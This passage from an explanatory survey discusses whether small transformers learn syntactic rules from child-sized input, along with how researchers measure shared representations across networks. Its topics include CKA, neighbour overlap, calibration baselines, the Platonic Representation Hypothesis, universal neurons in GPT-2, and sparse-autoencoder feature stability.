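| Question formation | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 60.7 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 45.3 |
| *Wanna*-contraction | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 77.4 |

The transformers beat chance on all four phenomena with only 10 million words, as Yang and colleagues emphasise, but the five-word model scored higher on questions and almost the same on *wanna*. A transformer's score of 55.7% or 77.7% is therefore not evidence that it has learned a rule about structure, since a model can do as well by tracking short sequences of words. Islands and binding provide better evidence, because the transformers beat the simpler model on both.

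The binding score of 52.8% is also very close to chance. The statistical test treated the pairs as independent, but the researchers had generated them from templates, and pairs from the same template resemble each other, much as neighbouring societies do. The improvement to 65.1% with 50 million filtered words is more convincing.

Averages hide large differences between subtypes. With 10 million filtered words, the transformers scored 93.7% on one type of island and 37.4% on another. On binding, they scored 61.0% when they had to choose the nearer of two people, but 44.6% on sentences like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where the right choice depends on how the nouns are related grammatically. Even with 100 million words, they scored 91.1% on the first type of binding sentence but only 55.1% on the second. Much of the progress on binding could therefore have come from a preference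 for nearby nouns.

The transformers did not get better at question formation, Chomsky's own example, with more data. After 100 million words they scored 51.9%, which was indistinguishable from chance, although this collection included the direct evidence. Putting the direct evidence back into the smaller collections also made little difference. The models had not learned the rule in either case, so this result does not show that direct evidence is useless. The low scores may be partly due to the test sentences, which contain phrases like "who the boy did see" that are unusual in ordinary speech. But GPT-2, which has the same design and trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7%, so the task is not impossible for a transformer.

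### Adding biases

If the transformers failed because they lacked the right bias, adding one should help. Yang and colleagues tried three, using 10 million words. They trained some models on sequences of nested brackets before any English, to bias them toward structures inside structures. They trained others to attend to words that were close together in the sentence's grammatical structure. A third group started with a strong bias toward recent words that gradually weakened, to imitate the growth of a child's memory.

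The bias towards grammatical structure gave the best results on three broad tests of English grammar, and the memory bias came next. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The structural bias helped with questions and binding but not with islands, where a combination of brackets and limited memory did better.

A nativist could point out that knowledge of structure helped with questions, as Chomsky would have predicted. But the researchers got the structures from a program that analyses English sentences, so those models received information about English as well as a general preference for structure. The experiment also tested only one way of building in each bias. These versions did not solve the whole problem, but others might.

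### What a successful model can refute

If a nativist claims that no learner could acquire a rule from a child's input without innate syntax, one counterexample would refute the claim. A model is a counterexample if it lacks innate syntax, trains on input no richer than a child's, and really acquires the rule, even if it does not learn the way children do.

The transformers in PoSH-Bench meet the first condition, since their architecture and initial weights contain no rules of grammar. They roughly meet the second. Their text lacked the tone of voice and visible surroundings that help a child, but it included more written language, and the models could go over it repeatedly (ten times in the experiment with added biases). They meet the third condition only in part. They are good evidence that a general learner can pick up some restrictions on islands without innate syntax, which weakens the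 claim that innate syntax is the only route, but they are not a counterexample for questions.

A model's success cannot show that children learn in the same way. Children might have innate syntax even if they could have learned syntax without it, just as the canaries can develop their song with or without a tutor. A model's failure also cannot show that children need innate syntax, because a different general learner might succeed with the same input. For example, the five-word model failed at binding, while the transformer made progress on it, and neither had any grammar built in.

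Millière (2024) argues in *Language Models as Models of Language* that models can still help narrow down theories of how children learn, because researchers can control exactly what is in a model's training data. He considers the evidence so far tentative, which seems right. Each time a model learns a rule, the estimate of P(universal | learned) for that rule should rise by an amount that depends on how closely the model's situation resembles a child's.

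### The nativist and empiricist readings

For nativists, the most important result is that children do much better than the models. Children's accuracy on binding rises from 57.5% at about four to 89.4% at about six, while the transformers reached only 73.1% after 100 million words, more than most children have heard by six. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the children acted out sentences or answered questions, while the models compared pairs of sentences. But the models improved slowly with more data, and on questions they did not improve at all. If a powerful general learner cannot find the rule in 100 million words, a nativist can reasonably say that children bring something to the task that the model lacks. King goes further and argues that models have no bearing on how humans learn, because they rely on rich input and children learn despite poor input. This is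 a fair point about the largest models, but not about models trained on as few words as a child hears.

Empiricists can answer that children learn from more than words. Children also see what people are talking about, want things, and get replies. A model that has only text might therefore need more language than a child does, for reasons unrelated to grammar. Futrell and Mahowald also warn against treating the limits of current research as limits in principle. They see language models as model systems that show how a learner can acquire linguistic structure and suggest hypotheses about how people do it. In their view, the models don't replace linguists' theories.

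Both readings fit the results, because children differ from these models in innate endowment as well as experience. To separate the two, researchers would have to change one at a time. They could give the same models pictures, sounds and conversation along with the words. If the gap closed, the children's advantage would lie in their experience. If it remained, the case for a richer innate endowment would be stronger, but researchers would still have to find out whether the missing part was specific to language.

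## Measuring whether independently trained networks share representations

Two language models can score equally well on a test of grammar and still represent sentences differently. To find out whether every network in a population has a given representation, researchers have to compare the networks' internal activity. They need a measure of similarity and a baseline score for two networks with nothing in common.

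### Why researchers cannot compare networks unit by unit

If we swap units 1 and 2 in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function, but unit 1 now does what unit 2 did. Ten units have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and the random initial weights influence which one a training run ends up with. Unit 5 in one network therefore has no particular relation to unit 5 in another. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this as a lack of "natural correspondence" between the hidden neurons of different networks. The networks may also have different numbers of units.

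Researchers can look for each unit's best match in another network, as some studies of single neurons do, but a unit may have no close match. Suppose one network has a unit that responds to animals and a unit that responds to large things. Another network might have a unit whose activity is the sum of those two and a unit whose activity is their difference. The second network has the same information, but neither of its units matches either of the first network's.

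A measure of similarity should ignore differences like these, but it can ignore too much. The next layer's weights can undo any reversible linear change, meaning any mixing or stretching of the units' activity that loses no information. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure that ignores all such changes fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With three pictures and three units, for example, a linear change can turn almost any set of three activity patterns into any other, so the measure would treat nearly all representations as the same. Layers with thousands of units are common, so this is a practical problem.

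Kornblith and colleagues also argued that a similarity measure should be sensitive to stretching, where a representation is scaled more in some directions than in others. They wanted the measure to ignore only the order of the units, rotations and reflections of the whole pattern, and uniform scaling. The activations of networks trained from different initial weights tend to vary most along similar directions, and a measure that ignores stretching cannot detect this.

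### Centered kernel alignment and neighbour overlap

Their solution was to compare the inputs with each other inside each network, and only then compare the networks. Show the same n inputs to both networks, and subtract from each unit's activity its average over the inputs. For inputs i and j, multiply each unit's activity for i by its activity for j and add up the results. Call this sum Kᵢⱼ in the first network and Lᵢⱼ in the second. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is then

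CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. The score is 1 if the two sets of similarities are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose the inputs are pictures of a mouse, an elephant, a bicycle and a lorry. Network A has one unit, with activity +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. Network B has one unit, with activity +1 for large things and −1 for small ones. The CKA between A and B is 0. Network C has both units, and its CKA with A is 0.71. If C's size unit becomes ten times as active, the CKA between A and C falls to 0.01, although C still distinguishes animals from vehicles just as well.

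Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap discards more information. For each input, find the k other inputs whose activity patterns are closest to it in each network, and count how many appear on both lists:

neighbour overlap = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours / k)

This measure ignores exact distances and everything beyond the k nearest neighbours. If C's size unit has 0.9 times its original activity, each of the four pictures has the same nearest neighbour in C as in A. The mouse's, for example, is the elephant in both. With k = 1, the neighbour overlap between A and C is therefore 1, while their CKA is 0.78. The overlap would also stay the same if all of a network's animal pictures were much further from its vehicle pictures, as long as each picture's neighbours stayed within its own group. CKA would change, because it depends mostly on the largest differences among the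 inputs. Researchers therefore call CKA a global measure and neighbour overlap a local one.

Whether two networks "share a representation" depends on which differences count, just as whether all languages have vowels depends on what counts as a language. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that researchers must specify which differences count before they can assess whether networks converge.

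### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and the hypothesis is that networks represent that world increasingly well as they get larger and learn more tasks.

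Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from two comparisons. The first measured neighbour overlap among 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on other visual tasks resembled one another more than models that did poorly. The second compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions, and treating each picture and its caption as the same input. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. Language models with more overlap also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

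The overlap was small. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for one vision model and one language model and got 0.135, so on average the two shared between one and two of each picture's ten nearest neighbours. They also point out that Huh and colleagues had found only a weak trend when they used CKA. The evidence therefore supported a trend towards a shared representation, not one that every network already had. Huh and colleagues accepted that the trend might not lead to identical representations, because different senses provide different information. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

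### How unrelated networks can get high scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that part of this trend came from the similarity measures, which can give larger networks higher scores just because they are larger.

To estimate a null baseline, they shuffled the inputs of one network, so that the activity produced by a picture of a horse might be paired with the activity produced by a caption about a bridge. Shuffling leaves each network's activity unchanged but destroys any relation between the two networks, so the average score over many shuffles is the score expected by chance.

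For neighbour overlap, the baseline is simple to calculate. After shuffling, each of an input's k neighbours in one network has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k neighbours in the other, so the baseline is

k / (n − 1)

With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, this is about 0.01, however many units the networks have.

CKA behaves differently. Suppose two networks each have d units, and all their activity consists of independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. An input's similarity to itself is then about d, because it is a sum of d squares. Its similarity to another input is a sum of d positive and negative numbers that mostly cancel, with a typical size of √d. In the top line of the CKA formula, the products for different inputs roughly cancel too, but the n products for inputs paired with themselves are all about d², giving nd².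 Each sum of squares in the bottom line is about nd² + n²d. Dividing gives

CKA baseline ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks would therefore get a CKA of about 0.09 if they had 100 units each, 0.5 if they had 1,000, and 0.8 if they had 4,000. So a CKA of 0.5 can be strong evidence of similarity if the layers are narrow but no evidence if they are wide, because the likelihood ratio depends on how probable that score would be if the networks were unrelated.

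The baseline is high because every input is similar to itself in both networks, and CKA counts this as agreement. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a corrected version that removes this effect, and Gröger and colleagues found that shuffling gave nearly the same correction. The problem also affects networks that really are similar. They proved that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA can approach 1 as the networks get wider even if its true value is, say, 0.25.

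Greater depth also inflates scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the highest score. A 24-layer network and a 32-layer network have 768 pairs. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 10 would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. The effect is smaller in real networks because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper networks still provide more chances for a high score.

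Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeating the whole procedure on shuffled inputs. They applied the same shuffle to every layer of one network, compared all pairs of layers, and kept the highest score. After several hundred shuffles, they set a threshold that chance would exceed only about 5% of the time, and calculated

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

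The adjusted score is 0 if the raw score is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several photographs of the same building, a shuffle that ignores the groups gives the wrong baseline. This is a version of Galton's problem, and Gröger and colleagues recommend a shuffle that keeps the groups intact.

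### From Plato to Aristotle

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of vision and language models using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to the vision models. Calibration reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, and from 0.65 to −0.01 for the version of CKA that corrects for self-similarity. For neighbour overlap, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

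They concluded that global convergence largely disappears after calibration but that networks do converge to "shared local neighborhood relationships", which they called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. As models became more capable, their representations increasingly placed the same inputs near each other, but the distances between those inputs did not match.

The Aristotelian hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one and follows from it, since two networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours. Gröger and colleagues found that all 204 pairs of models were more similar than chance, both by CKA, which measures global similarity, and by neighbour overlap. The growth of global similarity with ability largely disappeared, though the remaining correlation of 0.45 still indicates some growth. The 204 pairs are far from independent, because they reuse the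 same 29 models, which belong to only three families of language models and five of vision models.

### How local is a neighbourhood?

Koepke and colleagues questioned whether the shared neighbourhoods were local. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 pictures. In a collection this small, a picture of a car may have only a few other vehicles near it, so two models can share neighbours just because both separate vehicles from everything else.

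Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 pictures but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. With k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million, still far above the chance level of less than one in a million. For a picture of a car, the vision model might now find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. The overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so a large collection does not by itself make the overlap vanish. When they instead kept k at 1% of the collection as it grew, the overlap between vision and language models was stable.

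They inferred that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. On this view, even the local similarity that survived calibration is coarse. The mismatch may instead arise because short captions leave out details visible in the pictures, so Koepke and colleagues tried longer captions. Similarity rose at first but stopped rising between 100 and 250 words. With 500-word captions, they compared how models ranked the distances between all pairs of pictures. The rankings from a vision model and a language model were only 51–58% as similar as those from two vision models. When similarity was measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences, the vision and language models were 83–92% as similar as two vision models.

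They also checked whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 pictures. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer models' similarity to the vision model levelled off instead of following the trend. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or a common-sense test. Whether more capable models are more similar to the vision model therefore depends on how both capability and similarity are measured.

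### Relations or distances?

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues had compared two measures that differ in more than scale. Neighbour overlap is local and considers only which inputs are close to each other, while CKA is global and also depends on how close they are. Either difference could explain why the two measures gave different results.

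To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they built a minimum spanning tree, which connects all n inputs using n − 1 links with the smallest possible total length. They then measured the proportion of links that two networks' trees share. After calibration, this overlap still generally increased with model size, and across the 204 pairs it had a correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

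They then gave less weight to a shared link or neighbour if its length differed between the networks. At one setting, a 10% difference reduced the weight to 0.39, which cut neighbour overlap to 39% of its former value and tree overlap to 35%. A stricter requirement can only lower the scores, so the more important result is that their growth with model size also weakened as the requirement became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

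Their evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks. In an October 2026 reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour if no two distances are equal. In their vision–language pairs, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the trees shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly nearest-neighbour overlap, which explains the high correlation. The networks shared the remaining links more often than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this sharing increased with model size.

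They also tested whether vision and language models rank the distances between inputs in the same order and differ only in the sizes of those distances, as they would if one network exaggerated the large ones. If so, stretching one network's distances without changing their order should make them match the other's. Such stretching explained at most about 0.1% of the mismatch beyond what simple rescaling and shifting explained. The models therefore also differ in which pairs of inputs are further apart.

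### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues' main objection concerns calibration itself. They derived an exact formula for the CKA baseline of real networks:

CKA baseline = √(P₁ × P₂) / (n − 1)

P₁ and P₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two layers. If a layer's activity varies equally along 50 directions and along no others, its effective number of dimensions is 50, however many units it has. For the Gaussian example, the formula again gives about d/(n + d).

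The effective number of dimensions differs from layer to layer, so the CKA baseline does too. Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers after each shuffle, which put the threshold near the highest baseline of any pair. But the highest score on the unshuffled inputs may come from a different pair with a lower baseline.

Suppose a small model's best score is 0.5 and its highest baseline is 0.2. Using that baseline as the threshold, its calibrated score is 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. A larger model has a best score of 0.6, but one of its layers has a baseline of 0.45, so its calibrated score is 0.15/0.55, or about 0.27. The calibrated score falls with size although the raw score rises, even if the layer with the high baseline did not produce the larger model's best score. This cannot happen with neighbour overlap, apart from small random variations, because its baseline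 is k/(n − 1) for every layer.

Shi and colleagues checked this on four families of language models. They measured each trend as a rank correlation between model size and CKA with the vision models, where 1 means that CKA always rises with size and −1 that it always falls:

| Family of language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
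| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed, weakened or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score. It left the trend almost unchanged in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. Shi and colleagues had used the LLaMA-1 models' activity alone to predict a drop, before comparing those models with any vision model. They had also predicted a drop for Pythia, but that prediction was wrong. When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families.

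This is a good reason to doubt that calibration showed global convergence to be an artefact, but it does not establish that global convergence is real. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each. Three models can be ranked in six orders, so even a perfect trend would arise by chance one time in six. Shi and colleagues also tried calibrating each pair of layers before taking the best score. They expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction, but this method reversed it too. The results also depended on an even earlier step, how they rescaled the networks' activity before comparing it. For BLOOMZ's middle layers, switching to a simpler rescaling method changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Neighbour overlap is therefore also less reliable than its stable baseline suggests.

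The version of CKA that removes self-similarity should help settle the question, because its baseline is zero for every layer. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration eliminated the trend in this measure, but Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed it by no more than 0.06 in any family. The results may differ because Gröger and colleagues calculated one correlation across all their models, while Shi and colleagues calculated one within each family. For now, Shi and colleagues seem right that global convergence is an open question.

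### Networks that differ only in their seed

Shi and colleagues also answered Koepke and colleagues, arguing that at least part of the fall in overlap is due to a change of scale. With k fixed at 10, a larger collection of inputs makes the neighbours closer, so the measure tests for agreement on finer details. They measured overlap for different types of model pairs on collections of 256 to 16,384 pictures. Each time the collection doubled, the overlap typically fell by about a third between vision and language models and by about 14% between two vision models, whereas chance overlap would halve. For Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the overlap fell by less than 1%.

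Because the scale changes, two overlap scores are comparable only if k is a similar fraction of the collection in both. But this does not explain away Koepke and colleagues' finding, since identical representations would have the same neighbours at every scale. The Pythia models come much closer to this than the vision and language models do. The Pythia models' neighbourhoods were about as similar in fine detail as overall, so what they share does not depend much on the random seed. It could still come from their common architecture, objective or training data.

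Similarity scores also don't show what the networks share. Two networks may put the same pictures of horses close together because both represent horses, or because both represent the grass that horses usually stand on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that structural similarity alone cannot determine what a representation is about. Locke made a similar point about people who share a name for God but mean different things by it. To find out whether networks share a particular idea, researchers have to identify what each network's neurons or features respond to and test whether the networks use them in the same way.

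## Which neurons, features and algorithms recur across training runs

Researchers also search one network for counterparts of particular parts of another, because similarity scores for whole layers do not identify which parts the networks share. In *Convergent Learning* (2016), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues trained copies of an image classifier from different random weights and matched units whose activity rose and fell on the same images. Only some units had a close counterpart in the other copies. Some small groups of units covered the same range of activity patterns in two networks, although the individual units did not match. Later work on language models has found similar results.

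### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five networks with GPT-2's architecture and the same training data but different random seeds. They chose these conditions as the most favourable to universality. They recorded each neuron's activity over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculated its correlation with that of every neuron in the other four networks. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activity rises and falls in exact proportion.

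A high correlation could arise just because two layers carry similar information, whichever units carry it. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues also correlated each neuron with random mixtures of another network's neurons, which amounts to rotating that network's layers at random. Their score is

excess correlation = average over the other networks of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

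A neuron counted as universal if its score was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average best match of 0.8 and an average baseline of 0.2 scores 0.6 and passes.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. Most of the universal neurons had a clear role. Some respond to one particular word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet had a neuron that responds mainly to that letter. Others respond when the previous token contains a comma, and some respond to places in Canada.

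Even when networks have the same architecture and the same experience, most of their neurons depend on chance. Most of what they represent could still be the same, because two networks can hold the same information in neurons that do not match.

### The baseline depends on the network

The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and it is stricter for some networks than for others. Suppose another network contains an exact copy of a neuron, in a layer of d neurons that vary equally and independently. A random mixture of that layer will typically have a correlation of about ±1/√d with the neuron. If the layer has 100 neurons, the best of 100 mixtures would reach about 0.25, so the exact copy scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The best of 10,000 mixtures in a layer of 10,000 neurons would reach only about 0.04, which raises the copy's score to 0.96. A less exact copy might therefore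 fail in the narrow network and pass in the wide one.

Real neurons are far from independent, so the baseline may not fall in this way as networks grow. But comparing universal shares across networks of different sizes still requires the raw correlations and the baselines, not just the difference between them. Shi and colleagues found a similar problem with CKA, whose chance level varies from layer to layer.

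*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) points out that counting the sign of a correlation puts a network's own axes at a disadvantage, because a random rotation can match a target of either sign and the network's own axes cannot. Its main analysis therefore ignores the sign. Gurnee and colleagues kept the sign, so their score may slightly underrate real neurons. The effect is probably small, since keeping the sign changed only one conclusion in the 2026 study, about matches with brain recordings.

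Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universal neurons might become rarer in larger models, but the percentages they found in three models are not enough to tell. Pythia-160M is less than half the size of GPT-2 medium but has almost the same share of universal neurons.

### When they appear, and what happens without them

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined five small GPT-2 networks a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. The final share depended heavily on the threshold, at 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6, but the share grew during training at every threshold. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. In the first version of the paper, the researchers scored each pair of networks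 separately instead of averaging over all four partners, so their shares are not directly comparable with the 4.16% from 2024.

The study describes universal neurons as emerging early, but their share had already passed four-fifths of its final value at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. Its data therefore can't show when in that first quarter the neurons appeared, or whether they appeared at the same time in every run.

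Nandan and colleagues tested whether the universal neurons matter by setting their output to zero. The network's predictions changed substantially, most of all when the neurons were in the first layer. Zeroing all the non-universal neurons, about 95% of the total, reportedly changed the predictions very little. If this result holds, the network hardly needs most of its neurons, which is surprising enough to call for a repeat of the experiment. Gurnee and colleagues had also found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so removing one may do more damage for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would remove non-universal neurons with equally large weights.

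Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared the whole course of training across four runs of a transformer with only 3 million weights, each from a different seed. For each token in its context, they measured how closely the model's prediction depended on each of its 16 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text. They drew a map that placed tokens with similar patterns of dependence close together. As training went on, the tokens separated into regions, such as word endings, numbers and spaces. One region contained repeated sequences, where a model that has read "the cat" earlier in a text can predict "cat" after the next "the". The regions and the way they developed were much alike in all four runs, with some differences. This judgement rests largely on looking at the maps, and the sample is only four runs of one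 tiny model.

Behaviour also develops similarly in larger models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that language models go through consistent phases of behaviour during training, even when they differ in design, data and size. Its models include ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes. But networks can go through the same phases of behaviour using different internal mechanisms.

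### Larger models share more neurons but a smaller fraction

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite network. They subtracted no baseline, and compared pairs of language models from different families, with up to about 30 billion weights, and pairs of vision models with up to 5 billion.

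The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a factor of 50. With a power of 0.6, the number of shared neurons would grow about tenfold over that range, and their share of all neurons would fall by about 80%.

Each curve is fitted to only three to six model sizes, so the close fit is less impressive than it sounds. The controls are more convincing. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with size. Shuffling one network's inputs left only about 20 to 100 matches. The increase in matches with size therefore depends on what the networks have learned to respond to, not on larger networks having more candidates.

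Near-duplicate neurons could still distort the count. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons in one network that respond to the start of a text, and a rule that pairs each neuron with one partner will miss many of these duplicates. If larger networks have more duplicates, this could lower the shared fraction. Dravid and colleagues partly addressed the problem by accepting pairs of neurons that were among each other's top few matches. They found more pairs, but the number of pairs still grew more slowly than the networks.

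Their explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons. Each of the most useful features gets a neuron largely to itself, and the rest share neurons in combinations that differ from run to run. If the usefulness of the r-th most useful feature is proportional to 1/r^β, with β above 1, the number of features with their own neuron grows as the number of neurons to the power 1/β. Powers of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β of about 1.4 to 2. This agreement only weakly supports the explanation, because any power between 0 and 1 corresponds to some β above 1.

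The theory also predicts that shared neurons should become more selective as networks grow while other neurons do not, and Dravid and colleagues found this pattern. In the Pythia models, shared neurons responded more to code and mathematics as model size increased, although every size had trained on the same text. However, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found no reliable link between a model's universality and its size or accuracy across 162 vision models.

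### Features from sparse autoencoders

If most features share neurons, a search for matching neurons will miss them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It takes in a layer's activity and reproduces it as a sum of a few items from a long list:

activity ≈ z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + z₃e₃ + ... + b

Each e is a direction, a fixed pattern of activity across the layer's units, and b is a constant pattern. Each z is the strength of its direction for the current input, and nearly all the z values are zero. Researchers call a direction together with its strength a feature. The autoencoder learns the directions by gradient descent from random initial weights, so it has its own random seed.

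The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend heavily on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The autoencoders shared just 30% of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction, defined as a cosine of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The average feature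 reappeared in about three-quarters of them.

Removing the stable features harmed both the reconstruction of GPT-2's activity and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones did. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or to punctuation. Training the autoencoders for longer made more features stable, but only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

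When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared. Automatically generated explanations of the features could still score well, so a plausible description of a feature is poor evidence that another run would find it.

### Why a space can recur when its directions do not

Suppose part of a layer's activity varies in three dimensions, and one autoencoder describes it with three directions at right angles: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another autoencoder uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. These are also at right angles to one another, and combinations of either set can reach every point in the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, or about 0.67, so the autoencoders share no features by the 0.7 criterion.

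Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability arises because different autoencoders represent the same subspace with different features. The main directions spanned by one autoencoder's unstable features accounted for another's unstable features almost as well as for its own. They also built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 nearly every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

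The artificial data show that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't show how many of GPT-2's unstable features it explains. Those features are also much less confined than features in a plane would be. By one measure, they spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones.

### Differences between tools and differences between networks

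The experiments of Paulo and Belrose and of Gerasimov and colleagues don't test whether independently trained language models differ, because each comparison applied its autoencoders to the same model. The disagreement comes entirely from the autoencoders, and it varies with their type. Gerasimov and colleagues compared two types that reconstructed GPT-2's activity equally well. In the type that kept a fixed number of features active, 11.8% of features were unstable, compared with 3.8% in the type that learned a separate activation threshold for each feature.

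This limits how closely any two networks can appear to match. If autoencoders trained separately on one network share only three-quarters of their features, autoencoders trained on two identical networks would also share about three-quarters. A 70% match between two different networks would then be close to the highest possible, though it might look like evidence that 30% of their features differ.

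Training one autoencoder on several models avoids the problem. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single list of 32,768 features for a group of language models. For features active in at least two models, the median correlation between models was 0.89. Two autoencoders trained separately on the same model, with different seeds, reached only 0.77 when their features were matched afterwards. Training on all the models together does bias the shared list towards what they have in common. The individual units of the models' layers had a median correlation of just 0.14, so matching units one by one would have missed most of the agreement.

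Another approach is to apply one network's autoencoder to a second network. Because the autoencoder stays the same, a failure would point to a difference between the networks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that two runs learn the same features but represent them in different directions, so the features match once a researcher rotates one run's activity to line up with the other's. It predicts that, with this correction, autoencoders will transfer between runs better than tools that work on the weights, and describes its results from a toy model and Pythia as consistent with this. If so, the difference between runs is real but limited, because rotation doesn't change the distances between inputs.

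The way transformers are built is consistent with some neurons being universal. Inside a transformer's neuron layers, a fixed function acts on each neuron separately. This gives individual neurons a special role and can lead different runs to learn the same ones. The activity that passes between layers has no such built-in axes, so each run can orient it differently.

### One algorithm or several

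Two networks might also use different features to run the same algorithm, or similar features to run different algorithms. Researchers have studied this mostly in small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks, where they can work out the whole algorithm.

A common task is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A network could memorise a table of answers, but networks that learn the task well often place the numbers around a circle. If each hour is 30 degrees, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. There are then at least two ways to get the answer:

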